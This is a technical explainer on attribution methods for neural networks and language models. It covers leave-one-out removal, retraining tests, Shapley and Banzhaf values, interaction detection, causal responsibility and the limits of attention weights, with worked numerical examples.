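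The distortion also affected explanations. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours for the removed patches, the explanations agreed with each other little more than random explanations would. An analyst who tried only black could easily have attributed the result to the classifier alone, when it also depended on the colour.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the fall in accuracy occurs because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them,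 but the original network could not use it.

The opposite error also occurs, where information disappears and the output stays the same. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer didn't change. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when only "did" remained of the question, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

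On that dataset, the shortened questions averaged 2.27 words. People who answered the original questions scored 80.58 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer, compared with 31.72 for people who saw the shortened versions. Feng and colleagues blame the models for being overconfident when given meaningless inputs. In one example, deleting "Broncos" from a question about where the Broncos practised had little effect, although the passage described two teams. Leave-one-out would correctly show that the model barely used the word, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the question did not need it. These models predate today's large language models, so the figures may not apply to newer models.

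Deleting whole sentences probably causes less trouble than blacking out patches of an image, because the remaining text is often ordinary. Deleting single words is riskier, and so is deleting most of a passage at once, as ContextCite sometimes does when it removes random subsets.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a fairer way to test importance scores. Their method, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. Because the new networks were trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy should mean that information is missing. By this test, several popular methods identified important pixels no better than random selection did.

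A small experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why retraining helps. They created data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features as most important. Removing features in that order without retraining quickly reduced accuracy, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

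However, retraining produces a different network from the one the analyst set out to explain. Suppose the original bridge program depended entirely on the north sensor. If the analyst removes that sensor and retrains, the new program can learn to copy the south sensor and keep its perfect accuracy. Retraining therefore measures what information remains in the data. Even that measurement can be wrong, because the positions of the missing pixels can be a clue to the right answer, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out.

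Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness. Blurring the maps of importance scores, which cannot add information about the network, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurred scores select compact areas, and removing a compact area of a photograph destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half the pixels were removed at random and 28% when a single random rectangle of the same size was removed. A good ROAR result can therefore reflect the shape of the removed area rather than how well the scores describe the network.

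### Models trained to handle missing inputs

Another response is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of ResNet-50 on photographs with half the patches missing, and removing patches then changed their predictions much less often. They also tested a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. They could drop the tokens for the removed patches instead of blacking out the patches, which avoided most of the bias without retraining.

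In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the model's outputs without changing the model. Their method applies a linear transformation to the model's class scores, fitted so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on the intact inputs. They tested it on medical tasks, including questions for Llama-3.1-8B in which a dummy word replaced some of the original words. The correction consistently reduced missingness bias and sometimes worked better than retraining.

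The bias measure compares how often the model predicts each class before and after the removal. If a model classifies half of all intact brain scans as healthy, but 90% of scans with patches missing, the measure counts the whole shift as bias. Some of the shift may be reasonable, since a missing patch may have contained the tumour. The method also needs a fixed list of classes, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than free text. The resulting explanations describe the model together with its correction.

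*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained to fill in text in which mask tokens replace random tokens. The share of tokens replaced varies from none to all. The model thus learns to treat the mask as missing information, which makes the mask a trained absence baseline. To score a token, the analyst replaces it with the mask and measures the change in the output's logit.

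Madsen and colleagues use this idea to define faithfulness, which other researchers often describe only loosely as reflecting the model's real reasoning. Under their definition, scores are faithful for a specified set of interventions if they meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a chosen tolerance.
- **Validity:** training prepared the model for the inputs that the interventions produce.

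Leave-one-out effects can be added together and checked against the effect of removing the same sentences at once. In the bridge passage, the effects of the flood and reopening sentences add up to a predicted fall of 3.85 in the log-odds of "no", and the actual fall is 4.19. For all three sentences, the predicted fall is 3.96 and the actual fall is 2.69. With a tolerance of 0.5, the scores would pass for the pair but fail for the whole passage.

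Validity is harder to judge for an ordinary language model. Madsen and colleagues say that inputs altered with zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks are not valid. Deleting a sentence is less clear, because ordinary training includes many short passages but does not specifically prepare the model for missing sentences. Validity also guarantees only that the model was trained on such inputs, not that it handles them well.

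Training with missing inputs also changes what the scores measure. Covert and colleagues note that a model trained this way learns to approximate the conditional average, its best prediction from the inputs that remain. If the bridge program had trained with sensors missing at random, it would have learned to use either sensor. Removing the north sensor would then leave the output unchanged, and that result would accurately describe the new program. Training this way removes the off-distribution problem, but overlapping inputs can then hide each other's influence.

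### Removing inputs to test removal scores

Tests such as the top-k drop are partly circular when they use the same kind of removal as the scores they check. Suppose a method scores words by setting their vectors to zero, and the test removes words the same way. If zeros disrupt the model, the method will give high scores to the words whose removal disrupts it most, and the test will confirm those scores, even though both results could be artefacts of the zeros.

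Jain and colleagues found a related failure in ResNet-50. They blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. Random rankings did about as well as LIME's, because the blacking out itself affected the answer more than the choice of patches did. When they dropped tokens from the vision transformer instead, LIME's rankings clearly beat random ones.

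Testing with a different operation reduces the circularity. For example, an analyst could score sentences by deleting them, then test the scores by blocking attention. Scores that pass both tests are less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one operation. However, a method could also fail the second test because it answers a different question.

Tests can also be unfair when they remove different amounts of text for different methods. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) identified this problem in two tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, sets the vectors of the other words to zero and checks how well the original output is preserved. Soft-NC instead removes words with those probabilities. A method that gives higher scores overall therefore keeps more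 words in Soft-NS and removes more in Soft-NC.

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. They rank the words identically, but Soft-NS keeps an average of 2.4 words for the first method and 1.94 for the second. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

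Here m is the number of words, sᵢ is the score of word i and α is the power. In the example, the second set of scores is the square of the first, so the correction makes the two sets identical and they get the same result. Repeating the test for many values of π also shows whether a method finds a few words that are enough to preserve the output or spreads its scores over many words.

Huang and Chan compared methods on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test removed high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. The correction equalises only the expected number of words, so "flood" and "the" count the same even though they carry very different amounts of information. The corrected tests also still replace words with zeros, which ordinary training does not prepare a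 language model to process.

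## Who gets the credit when inputs overlap or work together?

Leave-one-out can miss evidence the model used when another part of the input contains the same information. Suppose a passage contains the sentences "A flood closed the Harrow bridge in 1951" and "The Harrow bridge shut in 1951 because of a flood", and a user asks when the bridge closed. The model can answer "1951" from either sentence, so removing just one doesn't change the output, and both get a removal effect of zero.

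Now suppose the passage instead contains "The Harrow bridge closed in the year of the great flood" and "The great flood came in 1951." The answer depends on both sentences, so removing either one leaves the model unable to answer, and each gets full credit.

These are an OR case and an AND case. Let v be 1 if the model answers correctly from the sentences it has, and 0 if it does not:

| Sentences present | v in the OR case | v in the AND case |
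|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In both cases, the two sentences together raise v by 1, but the leave-one-out effects add up to 0 in the OR case and 2 in the AND case.

### Shapley values

An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all orders in which the inputs can be added, and these values always sum to the right total. In the OR case, the first sentence added contributes 1, and in the AND case, the last one does. Each sentence comes first in half the orders and last in the other half, so it gets one half in both cases. Shapley values therefore find the redundant evidence that leave-one-out misses, but they cannot distinguish it from evidence that works only in combination.

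For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of input orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* is one of many papers that justify this formula by its axioms. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four, which only the Shapley value satisfies together:

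- Efficiency: the scores add up to v with all inputs minus v with none.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Missingness: an input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two other functions, each input's score is the sum of its scores for those functions, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies every score by it.

Any method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry gives each sentence a score of one half in both cases, because the scores must add up to 1 and the two sentences are interchangeable. The scores therefore can't distinguish OR from AND.

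### What a linear fit measures

ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random subsets of the context, measures something slightly different. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each sentence stays. The presence of one sentence is then uncorrelated with the presence of any other, so a regression without a penalty gives each sentence the weight it would get in a regression of its own:

weight(i) = Cov(xᵢ, v) / Var(xᵢ) = E[v | i present] − E[v | i absent]

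Here xᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if absent. The other sentences vary in the same way in both averages, so the weight equals the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets S of the other sentences. This is the Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who analyzed weighted voting in 1964.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) presents Shapley and Banzhaf values as different weightings of the same contributions. The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight, while the Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight. Regression can also produce Shapley values if it weights the subsets accordingly. KernelSHAP estimates them this way because computing them exactly is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). ContextCite weights subsets equally, so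 its scores approximate Banzhaf values, but they tend to be too small because its lasso penalty pulls the regression coefficients towards zero.

The difference between Shapley and Banzhaf values matters when a passage repeats itself. Suppose three sentences each give the closing year, and any one of them is enough. Each has a one-in-three chance of coming first in a random order, so its Shapley value is 1/3. A random subset of the other two is empty one time in four, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4, and the three Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4. With ten copies, each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.002. An analyst who relied on a linear fit could conclude that none of the ten mattered.

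When the input has no duplicates, Banzhaf and Shapley values are often close. For the original bridge passage, the linear fit gave Banzhaf values of 2.67 for the flood sentence, 0.72 for the reopening and −0.43 for the opening. The Shapley values are 2.58, 0.62 and −0.52. Before rounding, these add up to 2.69, which is exactly how much the whole passage raises the log-odds. The Banzhaf values add up to 2.96.

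Repetition also causes a problem for Shapley values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that duplicating one input can change the score of another. In the AND case, each sentence gets 1/2. If the passage repeats "The great flood came in 1951", each copy gets 1/6 and the sentence about the bridge rises to 2/3, although the repetition adds no information. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree if only one of them counts a duplicate as a separate feature.

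### Interaction scores

A third number separates OR from AND:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For two inputs, the interaction is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND. It also equals 2 × (leave-one-out effect − Shapley value) for either input, so an analyst who has computed both values can already tell OR from AND.

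In a longer context, the interaction between two sentences can depend on which other sentences are present, so analysts usually average it over sets of the others. This average can hide large differences. In the original bridge passage, the interaction between the flood and reopening sentences is −0.33 when the opening sentence is present, as it is in the user's prompt, and +0.74 when it is absent, for an average of about 0.2.

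*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the pairwise formula to AI systems that control robots, treats a positive score as evidence that two inputs complement each other. A negative score is ambiguous because it can mean that the inputs are redundant or that one suppresses the other's effect.

### Backup causes

Lawyers and philosophers have long struggled with the OR case. The law's "but-for" test counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Leave-one-out applies the same test and reports the size of the change. David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory of causation developed a similar idea.

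The test fails when a backup cause exists. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise, so the test wrongly rules out Suzy's throw as a cause. Philosophers call this preemption. If both rocks hit at once, they call it overdetermination, which is closer to the OR case.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of the theory. Hitchcock (2007) thought that none of the many attempts to solve the two problems was entirely satisfactory.

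Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential repair to the but-for test, which is to apply it after hypothetically changing something else. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw. Likewise, if one sentence in the OR case were missing, the answer would depend on the other, so both sentences count as causes.

Without restrictions, this move would also make Billy's throw a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. They also require the proposed cause to produce the outcome under the hypothetical change even when intermediate variables keep their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because his rock did not actually hit, and with that fact held fixed, his throw cannot break the bottle.

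*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the rule by letting the test hold other variables only at their actual values. Suzy's throw still passes, because if she hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had still missed, the bottle would have survived. In the OR case, neither sentence passes alone, because the other was in the prompt and the test must keep it there, so the cause is the pair, and each sentence is part of it.

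Someone who only edits text has no equivalent of the variable for whether Billy's rock hit. If a model read the year from one of two sentences and would have used the other only as a backup, removing each in turn could give both the same score. Telling which one the model used would require evidence from inside the network.

### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) turns Halpern and Pearl's original definition of causation into a score. If k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on a cause, that cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Anything that is not a cause gets 0. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote can change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. When Suzy's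 rock hits first, she gets 1/2 and Billy gets 0. If both rocks hit together, each thrower gets 1/2, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) confirms.

Applied to sentences, the four scores compare as follows:

| Case | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, either enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two sentences, both needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
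| Three sentences, any one enough | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Three sentences, all needed | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

Only responsibility both finds the redundant sentences and distinguishes them from sentences that the model needs jointly. It also seems to match human judgement fairly well. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility within a group. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted people's answers more accurately than a simple counterfactual model did.

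However, responsibility scores do not add up to a fixed total. They also require a yes-or-no outcome, so an analyst using log-odds would have to choose a threshold. Finding the smallest set of changes could take many runs.

### Finding interactions in long prompts

The number of possible interactions grows quickly. A context of 128 sentences has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier methods that score every group up to a given size could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

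It represents the model's output as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each group of inputs:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T)

The sum runs over every group T, and |S∩T| is the number of inputs in T that are present. With two sentences, the coefficient for the pair is one quarter of the interaction score, so it is −1/4 for OR and +1/4 for AND. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions, to choose which inputs to mask. Each large coefficient leaves a pattern in the outputs, and a decoder identifies which inputs produced it.

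Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages. SPEX predicted the model's output for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. In one 128-sentence example, the three-sentence group that SPEX ranked highest contained exactly the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much this agreement between SPEX and the annotators proves. The annotators marked which sentences were evidence but not how they combine, which SPEX also describes. Their agreement shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it correctly described how the model combined them.

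Interaction scores can also help explain mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement that one should not pull the lever 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

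The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs roughly 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of inputs interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one input from an important interaction were also important. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the fitted trees' behaviour.

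ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso without interactions, the approach that ContextCite uses. But its tests would require 1,792 to 7,168 runs for a 128-sentence context, while ContextCite often needs 32.

Thies and colleagues developed a successor, ProxySHAP, that calculates exact Shapley or Banzhaf interactions for the fitted trees and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the original model. Across 54 datasets, its errors were lower than ProxySPEX's, often by orders of magnitude, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. The correction helps mostly when there are fewer than 30 inputs and can make the estimates worse when there are more. Exhaustive checks were possible only up to 25 inputs, so ProxySHAP's accuracy on long prompts is harder to establish.

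Modelling interactions is not always worth the extra computation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the attention heads a model uses for mathematics. A method that ignores interactions searched all 1,024 heads in 300 runs and did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs on 96 heads. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original number of runs, but the comparison suggests that scores without interactions are enough when the goal is to find a few important parts.

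### Can Shapley values mislead?

Shapley values can give zero to the only input that matters. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that this can happen even when the values are exact. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example, a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0.

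Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Fixing x₁ guarantees this output whatever x₂ is. But if all four input combinations are equally likely, the average output is 3/4 with neither input known, 1 with only x₁ known and 5/4 with only x₂ known. Adding x₁ first raises the average by 1/4, and adding it second lowers it by 1/4, so its Shapley value is zero. The Shapley value of x₂ is 1/4. Leave-one-out does better here, giving −1/4 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

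Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the problem is the function v and that Shapley values are worth keeping. In their preferred version, v is 1 if fixing the inputs in a set guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. With this v, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0 in the example. Nobody can check such a guarantee against every possible text, so for complex models their software checks it only against a sample of inputs.

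Létoffé and colleagues compared the most important features under the new scores with those under SHAP. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is therefore too strong, although some overlap is likely by chance when there are few features.

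Kumar and colleagues make a different objection, that people often don't want to divide credit at all. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people tend to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Shapley values give the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. Leave-one-out gives the temperature 1 and the mutations no credit, which omits their role but is closer to the explanation people prefer.

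*Shapley in Context* (2026) defends Shapley values for language models that read financial text. It shows that when a fixed baseline replaces removed features, the values satisfy axioms based on financial knowledge and can be used to compare feature importance within and between models. This supports using them to rank features, but does not solve the problem of distinguishing inputs that overlap (OR) from inputs that work together (AND).

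### What additive scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the model's average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. SHAP has both properties.

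Suppose a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. The theorem states that for any score and any behaviour near the applicant's current income, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. The score alone therefore cannot reliably show whether more income would help or hurt. In the worst case, no test based on it can beat guessing:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

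Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test correctly identifies each of the two behaviours.

The proof works because the score also depends on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. The function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², from Kumar and colleagues, shows this. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so completeness requires a score of +2. But 2 is the function's maximum, so moving x in either direction lowers the output.

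The theorem describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found similar problems in trained networks. On eight datasets, they used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of random guessing on both questions. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

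*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about ranking features across retrained models. When two features are strongly correlated, retraining can produce equally accurate models that rely on different ones. A ranking must then change between models, misdescribe some of them, or leave the pair unranked. This is a serious problem for claims about the data, but less so for explaining one fixed language model.

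Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not directly cover removing sentences, because it concerns features with many possible values and a sentence is either present or absent. It also doesn't apply to leave-one-out, whose scores are not complete. But the OR and AND cases show a simple version of the same weakness, since their Shapley values are identical even though removing one sentence has an effect of 0 in the OR case and 1 in the AND case.

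Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This is often easy with text. An analyst who suspects that two sentences are duplicates can remove both at once, which takes only one more run than leave-one-out. In the OR case, removing both lowers v from 1 to 0.

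## Why can attention weights point to something else?

A token's effect on the answer depends on its attention weight, on what the head copies from its position, and on what the rest of the network does with that information. Attention weights cover only the first of these, though they seem easier to use for dividing the credit because the analyst doesn't have to edit the text and each head's weights already sum to one. A single head with three tokens is enough to show how weight and effect can differ.

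### One head, three tokens

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to tokens A, B and C. Their value vectors have many components, but only one direction matters here, the one that raises the log-odds of the answer. Along that direction the values are 0, 2 and −1, so the head's output is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5

If we delete token A and hold everything else in the network fixed, the weights on B and C keep their ratio and grow until they sum to one again. This happens because the head computes its weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each match score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. B and C then get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises to 1.25.

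| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output without it | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.14 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

The most attended token, A, carries no content along this direction, yet deleting it more than doubles the output. A takes up 60% of the weight without adding anything, which leaves less for B. In general, for a token with weight w and value v,

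removal effect = w / (1 − w) × (v − output)

A token's effect thus depends on how far its value is from the head's output. A token with a value of exactly 0.5 would have no effect here, even with a weight of 0.9. If the analyst ignores the signs of the removal effects, they rank the tokens A, B, C, as the weights do, but including the signs moves A from first to last.

The weight × value column gives a different kind of removal effect, the change in output if the analyst deletes a token's term from the sum and leaves the other weights unchanged.

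### The size of what a head copies

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each token by the length of its weighted value vector. Mathematicians call a vector's length its norm, so this is norm-based analysis:

score(i, j) = ‖weight(i, j) × value(j)‖

They applied it to BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes separator tokens, which are added to mark where each paragraph ends. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that these tokens receive very large attention weights, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions.

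For separator tokens, the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its value vector was −0.69, so the heads that gave them the most weight usually copied short vectors. For ordinary tokens, it was only −0.06. Clark and colleagues had guessed that a head puts its weight on the separator when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and the short vectors support that guess.

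Attention weights can also fail to show differences between ordinary words. In BERT, common words had shorter value vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its value vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. An attention map would therefore not show most of the reduction in what BERT's heads copy from common words such as "the".

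However, norm-based analysis measures only a vector's length, not its direction. In the one-head example, it would give C a score of 0.1 without showing that C lowers the output. A long vector can also point in a direction that has no effect on the choice between "no" and "yes". The analyst can measure each vector along the direction that separates the two answers, but this is less informative for earlier heads because later layers transform what those heads add. None of these versions shows that A lowers the output.

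### Tokens that absorb attention

Token A behaves like an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks. In Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads. Punctuation can also act as a sink, as can plain background patches in models that process images.

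A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one. A head that responds to dates, for example, must still assign all its weight when a passage contains no date. The excess weight goes to the sink, whose value vector is short, so the head adds little.

A token's meaning seems to matter little to whether it becomes a sink. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps at around the second layer, where the vector at that position also becomes extremely long. But *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in the chat version of that model, the value vectors of sinks are much shorter than those of other tokens. A sink can therefore have a huge activation and a large attention weight while contributing very little content.

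Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the first-token sink to two blocks of the network that respond to the token's position and do not require meaningful content. This suggests that deleting the first word of a text would often make the next word the sink. The removal effect could then be small, unlike in the one-head example, where no other token replaces A. If the software automatically adds a start marker as the first token, the analyst will probably never remove it.

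Sinks appear to be useful to the model. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which the vectors at different positions blend together too much as they pass through the layers. This fits the arithmetic above, where A limits how much the head adds from B. Peng and colleagues also found that models performed better when sinks formed earlier in training. A large weight on a sink can therefore serve a purpose without being evidence for the answer.

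An analyst might leave out the first token and rescale the other weights. That helps, but some models develop more sinks in their middle layers, particularly after extra training on mathematics. There is also no single mechanism to correct for. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce sinks in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and points out that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components.

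*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists gated attention among some newer designs that reduce sinks by changing the attention mechanism. With gated attention, the network can scale down a head's output directly, so it has less need to put spare weight on a sink. Two models could therefore rely on the same sentence but produce very different attention maps because only one has gates.

### From positions back to words

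An attention weight refers to a position, and after the first layer the vector at that position no longer represents only the word there. In the bridge passage, an early head may copy information about the flood to the position of "closed". A later head that reads from "closed" then also picks up that information, but the attention map shows the weight only on "closed". Information can also bypass attention through the residual path, the running total that each position carries from layer to layer.

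Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed attention rollout to trace weights back to the input. They average the heads in each layer into one table of weights, W, and mix it equally with the identity matrix, I, which represents the residual path. They then multiply the tables for all the layers:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout = A(last layer) × ... × A(first layer)

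For example, a network might have two layers and three positions: "flood", "closed" and the final position, which produces the answer. In the first layer, "flood" attends only to itself, "closed" gives a weight of 0.8 to "flood" and 0.2 to itself, and the final position gives 0.1 to each word and 0.8 to itself. In the second layer, the final position gives 0.1 to "flood", 0.8 to "closed" and 0.1 to itself. From the second layer's map alone, "closed" looks eight times as important as "flood". Rollout gives them nearly equal scores, 0.27 for "closed" and 0.24 for "flood", because much of what the final position reads from "closed" came from "flood".

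Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input word to the output. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is impractical for long texts.

They tested both methods on a transformer with six layers that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between those removal effects and each attention score over 2,000 sentences:

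| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights matched removal well only in the first layer, where each position still holds its own word. In the last layer, rollout raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.71, which suggests that mixing caused much of the disagreement in this small model. Rollout made little difference in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when it classified film reviews as positive or negative. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead of removal, and the correlations in the last layer were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

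*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that these tests used only scores from the network under study and no independent standard. This objection is weak if the aim is to find out what the network relied on, because the network's own response to removal is then the relevant evidence. The paper also objects, more fairly, that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with raw attention and not with other methods for scoring inputs.

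Rollout also ignores value vectors and feedforward blocks, and its scores are the same whether the analyst wants to explain "no" or "yes". It averages the heads, which gives a head that adds almost nothing the same influence as one that decides the answer, so some newer methods learn from removal results how much each head should count. *AtMan* (2023) presents a method that changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On questions about written passages, the paper reports an average precision of 73.7 for this method and 23.1 for rollout.

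Sinks make the problem worse in models that read from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If every later position in a 32-layer model gives the first token 60% of its attention, rollout moves 30% of the remaining weight to that token at each layer. By the last layer, the first token has more than 99.99% of the total. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favor early tokens in such models and suggested adjusting for the number of positions that can attend to each token. That adjustment corrects for a token's position, but probably not for its role as a sink.

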